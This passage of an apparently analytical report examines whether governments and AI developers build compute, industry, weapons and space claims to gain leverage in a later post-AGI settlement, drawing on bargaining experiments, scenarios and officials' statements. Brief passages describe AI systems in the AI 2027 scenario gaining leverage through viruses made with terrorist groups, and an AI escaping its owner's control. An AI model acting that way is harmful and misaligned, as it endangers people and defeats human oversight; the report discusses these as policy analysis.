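Half the participants saw a proposed split and could accept or reject it. The proposal divided the surplus equally, so the split was 305-244 for nearly equal pairs and 427-122 for very unequal ones. The remaining participants each named the amount they wanted without seeing their partner's demand, and the pair fought if the two demands added up to more than the prize.

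| | Nearly equal pairs | Very unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fights when players saw a proposed split | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Fights when players made their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| Average peaceful result from players' own demands (stronger, weaker) | 269, 268 | 312, 178 |

When players made their own demands, a small advantage brought the stronger player almost nothing. A large advantage brought more, but far less than the 427 points that splitting the surplus equally would have given. Stronger players who reached a deal averaged slightly less than the 318.5 points that stronger players earned by fighting. Weaker players averaged only 2.7 points from fights, so nearly all the benefit of peace went to them.

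Applying the previous section's formula to these results, with each player's predicted chance of winning as the share of capacity, gives a weight of strength, *m*, of about 0.02 for nearly equal pairs and 0.49 for very unequal ones. If states behaved like this, two evenly matched powers would have little reason to build up for a slightly better bargaining position, though each might still want a large lead. However, the figures cover only pairs that reached an agreement, so they leave out the strong players who demanded too much and had to fight.

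Strength mattered more when players could refuse an offer. In very unequal pairs, stronger players rejected the 427-122 split 8.6 per cent of the time. When Herbst and colleagues offered similar pairs 305-244 instead, stronger players rejected it 45.4 per cent of the time, even though their predicted earnings from a fight were only about 27 points higher. In nearly equal pairs, stronger players rejected an even split 35.1 per cent of the time. Weaker players also rejected about a third of the 427-122 offers. Fighting would leave them worse off on average, but it gave them a chance of finishing ahead of the stronger player.

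The experiment moderately supports the premise that bargaining terms reflect strength. It is probably weaker evidence of how states would treat strength they had paid for, because the players received their advantage by chance and could lose it in the next round. A government that had spent ten years building data centres might feel entitled to a return.

### Compute and weapons

Even if strength affects the terms, building capacity today makes sense only if that capacity will still count when the parties bargain. The table gives rough judgements for the main kinds of capacity.

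| Capacity | Would it count after an intelligence explosion? | How fast would it lose value? | Could a rival observe it? | Would an early lead compound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, because AIs run on it | Fast, unless the owner keeps adding more | Large sites, yes; their use, much less | Yes, through faster AI research |
| Weapons | If enough survive new defences | Fast for many types, perhaps slowly for nuclear weapons | Some types | Little |
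| Industry | Yes, as a base for making robots | Slowly, if factories can be converted | Mostly | Yes, unless rivals copy it |
| Supply-chain chokepoints | Until rivals find substitutes | Fast once rivals start replacing them | Mostly | Little |
| Territory on Earth | Yes, for energy, materials and room | Slowly | Yes | Little |
| Positions in space | Possibly far more than now | Slowly for good sites, fast for equipment | Large operations, probably | Possibly |

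The case that strength would matter is clearest for compute, which determines how many AIs a side can run and how quickly they can improve. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up its lead by returning to a safer, less capable design, but its larger stock of compute lets it pull ahead again within about two months.

But a country's share of the world's compute soon shrinks if it stops buying chips. Suppose that the world's total doubles every year and a country that owns half of it stops buying. Its share falls to a quarter after one year and to about 3 per cent after four. Chips bought now would then do little for a bargain in the 2030s, unless they had already helped the owner to gain something more lasting, such as better AI or the money to buy more chips. In the same story, the old compute helps to set the terms of the treaty, and the two countries then replace it with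 new chips that can run only the AI enforcing the treaty.

Theft can also erode a lead in compute. In the 2026 scenario, Chinese hackers twice steal the best American model and close most of the gap. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that theft would get much harder once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets or be in a position to spy. If so, a lead gained late in the race might last longer than one gained now.

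Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and need for electricity, but it is much harder to see what their chips are doing. The inspectors in the AI Futures Project scenario have to begin by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips. Even then, intelligence agencies can only hope that undeclared compute is below 5 per cent of the total. The visible sites are also easy targets, as when Iranian drones attack one in the United Arab Emirates, so a side that builds more data centres gives its enemies more to threaten.

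Weapons built before an intelligence explosion could become useless against those built after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine much better defences against long-range missiles, and undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines, ready to destroy them all at once. But a nuclear arsenal that could not win a war could still affect a settlement, as long as the rival was unsure that it could destroy every warhead. An arsenal might therefore remain useful in bargaining long after it had lost most of its military value.

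Some of the most frightening weapons may be cheap and quick to make. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get much of their leverage from viruses they develop within weeks, with the help of a few terrorist groups. If such weapons can secure a large share, a side could make them shortly before the talks and would have less reason to spend enormous sums on capacity years earlier. This is a problem for the third premise, that strength at the time of the settlement will depend on capacity built now.

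Secrecy affects weapons differently from the other kinds of capacity. In a laboratory arms race by Abbink (2019), players could spend money on weapons. The player with more weapons could pay to strike, which almost wiped out the other's earnings and ability to strike back. Deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's stockpiles, perhaps because neither could be sure of having more. A hidden arsenal may therefore help prevent an attack even if it does little to improve the terms of a deal.

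### Industry, chokepoints and the chance that one side outgrows the rest

Factories could become the most valuable thing to own if robots learn to build more robots. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how this growth might begin with AIs directing human workers, move on to fully automated factories and end with nanotechnology. They think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days. Existing industry would be useful at the start. In *AI 2027*, converting a tenth of America's car factories is enough to make about 100,000 robots a month.

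With growth this fast, the starting date can matter more than the starting size. If the number of robots doubles every month, a country that starts six months before an equal rival will have 64 times as many robots when the rival begins. A country that starts with twice as many factories is only one month ahead. The first country to develop sufficiently capable AI could therefore overtake one with far more industry, unless the larger country could quickly get the same AI. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss the reverse case, in which an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance.

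A large enough industrial lead would undermine the first premise, that several powerful parties will remain to make a deal. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how this could happen without a war. In its simplest model, AI lets each country turn output into more labour, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two countries that do not trade or share technology start with 60 and 40 units of output. When the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached 60. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller has 100, so the leader's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 86 per cent, and it would eventually exceed 99 per cent.

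A country with a quarter of world output, about the United States' current share, could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded with one another. It would first need to produce more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

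However, no country can make everything it needs, which gives smaller countries some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States cut off all trade, it would have to recreate ASML's work. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would still be ahead, and if its economy then doubled every few weeks, it could quickly make up the loss. The leader could also avoid the shock by replacing its foreign suppliers gradually.

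Chokepoints like ASML's are therefore strongest before or early in an intelligence explosion. Threatening to use one gives the other side a reason to find a substitute, and AI may make that search much faster. A middle power that relies on a chokepoint for leverage would do better to bargain early, or to trade it for something that lasts, such as guaranteed access to the best AI or a stake in the companies that own that AI.

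The spread of technology is a bigger obstacle to outgrowing the world. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn a lot by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales and stop a great deal of spying. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort.

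Forethought leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country from outgrowing them. A country that could see itself shrinking to 1 per cent of the world economy would have strong reason to threaten war while its threats were still credible, and the leader might prefer to offer it a deal. Several parties could then reach a settlement even though one of them would have dominated the world if left alone.

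The source of the growth would also affect bargaining. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an explosion driven by better software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, and one that also involves chip design and manufacturing to spread power across many countries and industries. In the second case, a settlement between several parties is more likely, and factories, suppliers and territory would have more influence on its terms.

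### Territory on Earth and claims in space

Land loses value more slowly than machines, and nobody can hide it. Sites for factories, power stations and mines could become scarce if the robot economy kept doubling. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robots fill their special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Extra land would not make a country's economy grow faster at first, but the amount of land the country owned could limit how large its economy eventually became.

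Space could make those differences look small. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have vastly more energy available. Forethought is unsure whether an early advantage would decide which country gained that control. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to take more than 90 per cent of the solar system, which would turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one, or only about 60 per cent, which would leave its lead unchanged.

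International law currently forbids countries to divide space between them. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, China and Russia, bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty or through use or occupation. Countries cannot easily avoid the ban by acting through companies, because the treaty makes them responsible for what their companies do in space. To divide space as in either of the two scenarios, governments would have to change the treaty, leave it or ignore it.

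The treaty does allow countries to build bases, and they keep ownership of the equipment they send. They must also show due regard for one another's activities and consult before doing anything that might seriously interfere with those activities. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, use these duties to justify safety zones. A country working on the Moon would announce an area around its site and ask others to coordinate with it before entering. Under the Accords, the zones should be temporary and respect everyone's right of access.

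In practice, a long-lasting zone could work much like a claim. Near the Moon's south pole, a few high ridges get sunlight for most of the year, and some nearby craters that never see the Sun contain ice. Suppose a country puts a power station on one of the best ridges and keeps it running for 50 years. It never claims the ridge, but nobody else can build there without interfering with the station. In later talks about the Moon, the country would expect to keep the site if the talks failed, so the site would be part of its disagreement point.

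Mining raises a similar difficulty. The Accords state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and a 2015 US law lets US citizens own what they extract from asteroids and other bodies. Under that reading, a company could take apart an entire small asteroid and own all the material without anyone having owned the asteroid itself. Other countries could dispute this, but no court has automatic jurisdiction over the matter, and any party can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

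Early occupation may therefore be worth more as a legal and political claim than as a source of strength. A rival that later developed self-copying robots could soon have far more equipment on the Moon than a base built with today's technology would hold. The base would keep its value in a negotiated settlement only if that rival still respected the claims of whoever arrived first.

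## Evidence that states and developers are building up for a later bargain

Compute, factories and sites on the Moon could all help a state or developer in a later bargain, but the fourth premise holds only if the people paying for them have that use in mind. The main evidence is what governments and developers say about why they are building, along with a few decisions that fit one motive better than another.

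Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Does the actor speak of a later settlement?
2. Does it treat capacity as a way to get a larger share?
3. Would it plausibly build less if the terms were already fixed?

A case is explicit if the actor links capacity built now to the terms of a deal after AGI or superintelligence. It is implied if the actor treats capacity as bargaining strength but has a nearer or vaguer negotiation in mind. If the actor does neither, the evidence doesn't show the motive, though the actor may still hold it privately. We can only guess how these actors would respond to fixed terms, because nobody has offered them any.

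### American officials on the value of a lead

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement in which President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This goal fits poorly with preparing for a bargain, since a side that nobody could challenge would have little to negotiate about. The government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, is closer to the bargaining argument because it predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Influence would then depend on capacity, as it would in a settlement that reflected each side's strength, but it would come from other countries adopting American products rather than from an agreement.

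The clearest American statements about bargaining come from Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who leads the AI talks with China. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said staying ahead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was in the lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

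Bessent reasons that strength makes the other side willing to negotiate, so the United States needs to keep its strength. The May talks were about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and he did not mention any later division of resources, though someone who believes this about talks on guardrails could easily believe it about talks on dividing resources. He was also describing China's motives, and he had a policy to defend. China had at least one other reason to talk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that looser American controls on chip exports were among Xi Jinping's main requests at the September summit.

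By September, Bessent was giving a different reason for staying ahead. He said at an event that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). This is fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government preparing for a settlement based on relative strength would expect a smaller share if it fell behind, not the loss of everything it cared about. Trump seemed to share the fear, telling reporters on a trip to Ireland a few days later that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

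After Xi's visit to Washington that month, Trump rejected the idea of joining forces with China on AI. Reuters (2026), in *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, quoted his explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". A government building up for a settlement should expect to use its lead to bargain eventually, but it might sensibly wait if it thinks the lead will grow, so Trump's refusal does not rule out this motive. However, he did not mention anything the United States might later get in return for its lead. Three days later he gave a commercial reason, that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

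### What the talks of 2026 bargained over

None of the agreements from these talks divides anything between the two countries, so a country with twice as much compute would get no more out of them than its rival. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

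Capacity did matter in the trade dispute surrounding the talks. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology days before the summit. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until later in November. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides did not resolve the dispute over the new limits. They also had until 10 January to extend their trade truce.

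Both governments clearly know how to use a chokepoint as bargaining leverage, which makes it more believable that they would think about a post-AGI settlement the same way if they expected one. But everything at stake in November was due within weeks. Chip controls are also useful in an outright race, because they slow the rival whether or not anyone ever bargains.

The evidence that the United States is building up for a later bargain is indirect, and comes mostly from two remarks by one official. A guaranteed share of post-AGI resources would probably not change American policy much, because the government would still want data centres for economic growth, exports and defence, and private companies pay for most of them.

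### China's plan and its suspicion of a pause

China published its own plan three days after the American one. According to Just Security's comparison of the two, *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*, the Chinese plan makes thirteen recommendations, on subjects such as shared infrastructure, common technical standards and help for poorer countries. The plan does not name the United States or any other country as a rival. In their public remarks around the 2026 talks, Chinese officials did not mention a later division or describe AI capacity as grounds for claiming a share in one.

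That silence is weak evidence against a plan to bargain, because a government that meant to bargain from strength in the 2030s would have no reason to announce it in a document designed to win friends. Those friends could also be useful in a later negotiation. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. In September, Pakistan, a founding member, warned at the UN Security Council against measures that deny countries technology in the name of safety. Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls. The organisation might give China similar support in a later settlement, but it also helps to spread Chinese models today, which is a sufficient reason to create it.

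China's reaction to proposals for a slowdown may be more informative. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the two countries to slow AI development together, and in China this looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. Each side apparently thought a pause would leave it worse placed than continuing. Both care about their relative position when an agreement takes effect, as the bargaining argument requires, but almost any rivalry would make them care about that. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that China is building up for a later bargain.

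### Smaller powers that want cards to play

Countries that cannot win the race, or at least their advisers, have been thinking more openly about leverage. In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy experts published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* through an Oxford University research group (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025). It proposes that "bridge powers" jointly build AI models that can compete with the best. Bridge powers are countries with serious AI talent and some infrastructure that are too small to keep up alone.

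They estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Their chart, which measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, shows the United States with 1,079,000 in October 2025, China with 231,000 and the other members of the G7 (a group of large rich democracies) with 79,000 combined.

Abecassis and colleagues think this leaves the bridge powers a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier could copy their data, withhold its best systems or demand less favorable terms of trade. If they limit their use of foreign AI, they fall behind economically and militarily. Building their own models would let them avoid both, and the models would also be "valuable cards" in future negotiations over AI. Even if the partnership did not lead the field, its members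 would have more power to stop the United States or China from setting the rules alone. Countries that wait may find that others have already entrenched their leverage.

This is close to the argument for building up capacity, including the view that a small amount can be worth having for a side that is far behind. But the negotiations are mainly about how the world governs AI. Abecassis and colleagues consider human-level AI plausible in the near future but do not discuss dividing resources after superintelligence, so the case for building up for that bargain is only implied. They are also advising governments, which may follow the advice for more ordinary reasons.

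Fixed terms might reduce this demand for compute more than in the American case, because a trusted guarantee of access to the best models would meet many of the bridge powers' needs. But the bridge powers may find it hard to trust such a guarantee. Abecassis and colleagues warn that providers can cut off access, that even openly released models carry licence conditions, and that security agencies may block the release of the most capable models. If the supplier could withdraw the guarantee, the bridge powers would still want their own models.

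The EU plans five "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. If all 500,000 chips arrive and each counts as one H100, the bridge powers could add them to the 79,000 in the chart. Their share of the combined total would then rise from just under 6 per cent in 2025 to about 10 per cent, assuming the American and Chinese totals double every year for two years. Newer chips would raise the share further, as each is worth several H100s. This would be real progress, but it might not help the bridge powers much if the terms depended on compute alone.

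### Leading first and offering terms afterwards

The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, proposes building a lead first and bargaining afterwards. It calls hopes for an early safety treaty fanciful because either side could too easily break away and race to superintelligence. Instead, an American-led alliance would build a healthy lead and use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Aschenbrenner's model is nuclear policy, in which the United States offered help with peaceful uses of the technology in exchange for limits on its spread. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China non-interference and some of the benefits of superintelligence in return for accepting the new rules.

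This answers the first two questions explicitly. But Aschenbrenner had in mind a decisive lead, which would leave America with no need to bargain. The American offer is mainly meant to stop a losing rival from lashing out while it still can, so the rival's share depends on how much harm it could do. Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead so that America would have time to slow down at dangerous moments. A fixed division that left China free to race would not have removed his fear of a Chinese victory or secured that time, so he would probably still have recommended the build-up.

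The Trump administration later adopted the first half of this sequence, seeking the lead, but not the second. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which is hard to reconcile with an American plan to enforce safety rules worldwide.

The other essay is *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chains, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" while sharing the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in return for their support. Eventually its strongest opponents would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain than fighting a superior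 enemy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the phrase "robust military superiority" as an example of the case for racing.

This is the best evidence for the fourth premise, because Amodei runs a company that spends heavily on compute. In his plan, the coalition first builds capacity, which later makes rivals willing to accept its terms. The plan may not explain what Anthropic buys, though, since the coalition consists of countries and Anthropic would need large data centres to compete for customers even without one. Fixed terms that guarantee every existing government a share might not satisfy Amodei, because they would also protect autocracies and he wanted democracy to spread.

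By January 2026 Amodei's emphasis had changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again argued for keeping chips from China, but mainly because the delay would give democracies a buffer of a few years in which they could develop AI more carefully. He thought a democratic coalition that led in powerful AI could defend itself against autocracies, contain them and limit their abuses of the technology. He wrote less about terms those autocracies might accept, which he had discussed explicitly in his 2024 essay and only implied here.

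In September 2026 Amodei went further and said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to Roytburg, he proposed to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check one another's compliance, and then set up a global alert system. These proposals address the dangers of AI and would apply equally to a country with 75 per cent of the world's compute and one with 5 per cent.

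### The other developers

The evidence for the other leading developers is thinner. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Taken literally, this is the opposite of building up for a bargain, because OpenAI would give up its position when it mattered most. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in the *Washington Post* that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one, which is a reason to lead but not a plan to negotiate. Altman told the Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. None of these statements connects OpenAI's compute with the share it would receive in a later bargain.

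Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote a company blog post in February 2025 arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI. The post referred to a global competition for leadership and called on companies and governments with shared values to work together, but it did not discuss a settlement with anyone else. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He may well have wanted influence over the outcome, but he may equally have wanted profits or feared what others would build. In September 2026, Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. This report classes the bargaining motive as absent for all three companies.

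| Actor | Speaks of a later settlement? | Treats capacity as raising its share? | Would build less under fixed terms? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | No, only of current talks | Yes, in current talks | Probably only a little | Implied |
| Chinese government | No | Not in public | Unknown | Absent |
| Abecassis and colleagues, for the bridge powers | Yes, about governing AI | Yes | Somewhat, if they trusted the guarantee | Implied |
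| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Explicit |
| Amodei, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Explicit |
| Amodei, 2026 | Only of safety agreements | Partly, as power to contain rivals | Unclear | Implied |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI | No | No | Unlikely while customers pay | Absent |

### Whether companies would be parties or suppliers

A developer has a bargaining motive of its own only if it expects to receive a share. The September talks suggest that governments would decide the shares. Altman and Amodei went to the Security Council to ask governments for rules, and Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, handle the negotiations with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the Trump-Xi summits in Beijing and Washington, but the two governments decide which chips Nvidia can sell and to whom. A company must also keep its data centres in some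 country, whose government can tax them, regulate them or take them over.

A company that supplies compute has different incentives from a party to the bargain. A state that expects more compute to bring it better terms will pay for more of it, offer cheap land or approve power stations faster. The company profits when it sells the capacity and may not care how the later talks go. It might even do well if the settlement gave its own country a poor share, provided the earlier build-up was large enough. A state's bargaining motive could therefore increase a company's spending even if nobody at the company has considered a settlement.

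A company could become a party to a later bargain in two ways. It could control AI so capable that its own government could not safely seize it. More ordinarily, it may have to bargain with its own government over who can use its AI, for what purposes, and who keeps the profits. This second kind of bargaining has arguably begun. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, mention that Bessent helped repair Anthropic's relations with the administration after the company fell out with the Pentagon. A government can push around a small supplier more easily than one it depends on, so a developer that expected a harder dispute of this kind after AGI would have a reason to become indispensable before then, in preparation for a domestic settlement.

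Abecassis and colleagues cite expectations that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and that China's total would be nearly $100 billion. Most of the money in the race is therefore American and private. If companies are only suppliers to the states that bargain, the bargaining motive can explain this spending only to the extent that governments encourage it or investors value a distant share of post-AGI wealth.

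### Profit with no bargain in view

Profit can explain why companies race without any theory about the distant future, since they would have to race even if they were certain that AGI would never arrive. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, while serving one more customer costs little, and Abecassis and colleagues expect a few companies to take most of the revenue as a result. A company that falls behind may lose its customers and then the money it needs to catch up.

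The hope of reaching AGI strengthens the commercial motive. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, the model's two key assumptions are that companies see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

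An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two companies could each develop AGI. Reaching it first is worth 100 to a company if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe is worth −300 to both. The risk of catastrophe is 28 per cent if one company develops AGI and 30 per cent if both compete to do so. Developing AGI alone has an expected value of −12, so neither company would start if it expected the other to stay out. But if its rival goes ahead, a company that stays out has an expected value of −84, because it shares the risk and cannot gain the 100. If it joins with an even chance of winning, its expected value is −55. Each company therefore races if it expects the other to.

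No one in this example bargains or expects to, yet the companies act as recklessly as parties building up for a settlement might. Dangerous speed is therefore not evidence of a bargaining motive.

### Security, and the fear of losing everything

Ordinary security concerns also give governments a strong reason to build. Armies and intelligence services can use AI now, and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would have been pointless if neither country planned to use AI in them. A country may want its own compute, like its own ammunition factories, so that nobody can cut off its supply in a crisis. Governments would have this motive even if they expected the current balance of power to last forever.

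The fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage is harder to separate from the bargaining motive. It can also justify almost any level of spending, because if coming second means permanent subjection, even a small reduction in the chance of it is worth a great deal. Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter sums up this reasoning. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. But Katzke and Futerman judged that December that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

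Katzke and Futerman argue that such a race defeats its own purpose. They accept the assumptions that usually support racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act rationally to survive. On these assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. The United States could avoid this only if the rival failed to notice the danger, which contradicts the assumptions; if the United States could hide an enormous project, which is probably impossible; or if the rival thought it could win the race itself, which means that America might lose.

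Winning would bring further dangers. An AI able to defeat a superpower's military could also defeat its owner if it escaped control, and control would be hardest to keep during the sudden leap in ability needed for a decisive advantage. Even if the AI stayed under control, it would give whoever ran it so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

If these arguments are right, a rational government that fears a rival's decisive advantage should want both sides to hold back. Governments may still race, because officials may not accept the arguments or may doubt that their rivals do. The paper weakens the case for racing but does not rule out fear as the real motive.

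Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* weakens the case for racing to superintelligence much more than the case for building up capacity before a bargain. They note that if AI improved military strength gradually, other states could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. States would then still have a motive to build capacity for bargaining. A leader persuaded by the paper might abandon the race to superintelligence and keep buying AI chips to bargain with.

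### Prestige

Leaders also like to be first. Trump has repeatedly spoken of leading China "by a lot" as valuable in itself. Participants in the contests run by Cason and colleagues worked harder than the prize justified, partly because they enjoyed winning. The United States kept paying for the race to the Moon after the 1967 Outer Space Treaty ruled out owning any of it. This is a useful precedent for the third question because a government seeking better terms in a later division of the Moon would have had much less reason to continue.

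The desire for prestige can also lead leaders to agree. Altman told *Fortune* in September 2026 that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. If leaders mainly want admiration, whether they race depends on what people admire, which might be easier to change than the military balance.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

The third question can mislead, even though it looks like the most direct test. In the earlier example, two companies race towards AGI with no bargain in view. If they commit to splitting the prize of 100 equally, whoever gets there first, and one goes ahead, the other now gets −48 by staying out and still gets −55 by joining, so it stays out. Going ahead alone is also worth −48, so neither company starts. The fixed division ends the race by removing the reward for being first, even though the race had nothing to do with bargaining strength.

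The proposed remedy might therefore help even if the bargaining motive is weak. For the same reason, an actor's willingness to slow down under fixed terms would not prove that it had been building up for a settlement.

A verified pause would give better evidence of a state's motive. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. If fear is the main motive, a state should stop once it can see that its rival has stopped. If it is building up for a settlement that tracks strength, it can still gain by continuing. In the earlier model of two equal sides dividing 100 units, with a weight of 0.2 on strength, suppose both have agreed to hold only one unit of capacity. If A spends 1 on a second unit, its share rises by about 3.3, so it has a reason to break the agreement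 even if it is certain that B will keep it.

The motives also lead to different predictions in other circumstances, roughly as follows.

| Main motive | If customers stop paying | If the rival verifiably stops building | If both sides trust a fixed division | What the owner would show or hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later bargain | Keeps building | Still wants a lead | Slows sharply | Shows most of its strength |
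| Profit | Slows sharply | Keeps serving customers | Little change, unless profits are shared | Advertises its products |
| Ordinary security | Keeps building | Slows somewhat | Slows only if the danger falls too | Hides military uses |
| Fear of a rival's decisive advantage | Keeps building | Slows sharply | Slows only if no side can break away | Hides its best models |
| Prestige | Keeps building for a while | May relax or boast | Little change | Announces everything |

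The most useful comparison is between how a government responds to a verified pause and how it responds to a fixed division of the eventual shares. A pause removes the danger that the rival will suddenly pull ahead but leaves the shares open, so a government that slowed its buildup only then was probably acting out of fear. If it slowed only after the shares were fixed, even though both sides could still build, it was probably building up to bargain. Neither arrangement has happened yet between the United States and China, but smaller experiments are possible. For example, if a bridge power received a binding guarantee of access to the best American models and then cancelled its plans for a data centre, it had presumably wanted the centre for access. If it went ahead anyway, leverage would become a more likely explanation, as would distrust of the guarantee.

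An actor's purchases could also indicate its motive. A company seeking profit should fill its data centres with paying work or with research that it expects to be profitable. Chips held in reserve, duplicate supply chains that will never cover their costs and early claims to good sites in space would be easier to explain as preparation for a conflict or a settlement. Secrecy would suggest preparation for a conflict, because a hidden weapon can win a fight but is hard to use in bargaining.

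Internal documents would be even better evidence. Examples would be a budget request that justified compute by its effect on a later agreement, a board paper on the company's position after AGI, or instructions to negotiators about which capacity to keep for future talks. Any one of these would be stronger evidence than many speeches about winning, because officials speaking in public have an audience, and "we must stay ahead" is convenient to say whichever of the five motives they have.

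## What happened before earlier settlements

Historians of earlier settlements often have evidence that is missing for AI, such as cabinet decisions, minutes of private meetings and the dates of government orders. These records sometimes show whether a party built up capacity because it expected a settlement or would have done so anyway. The best sign of a bargaining motive is that a party, once it expected talks, ordered something it never meant to use.

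What each party already held shaped the terms of the Washington Naval Treaty, the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and many fishing quotas. For Antarctica and part of the geostationary orbit, countries adopted rules intended to make existing holdings irrelevant.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships that strained their budgets. In November 1921 President Warren Harding and his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington. They proposed that the three navies scrap nearly all the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) they were building, destroy many older ones and start no new ones for ten years (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). The limits would be based on each navy's existing strength, including the work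 already done on unfinished ships. According to a press report of that month in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, a half-built ship counted for half its size.

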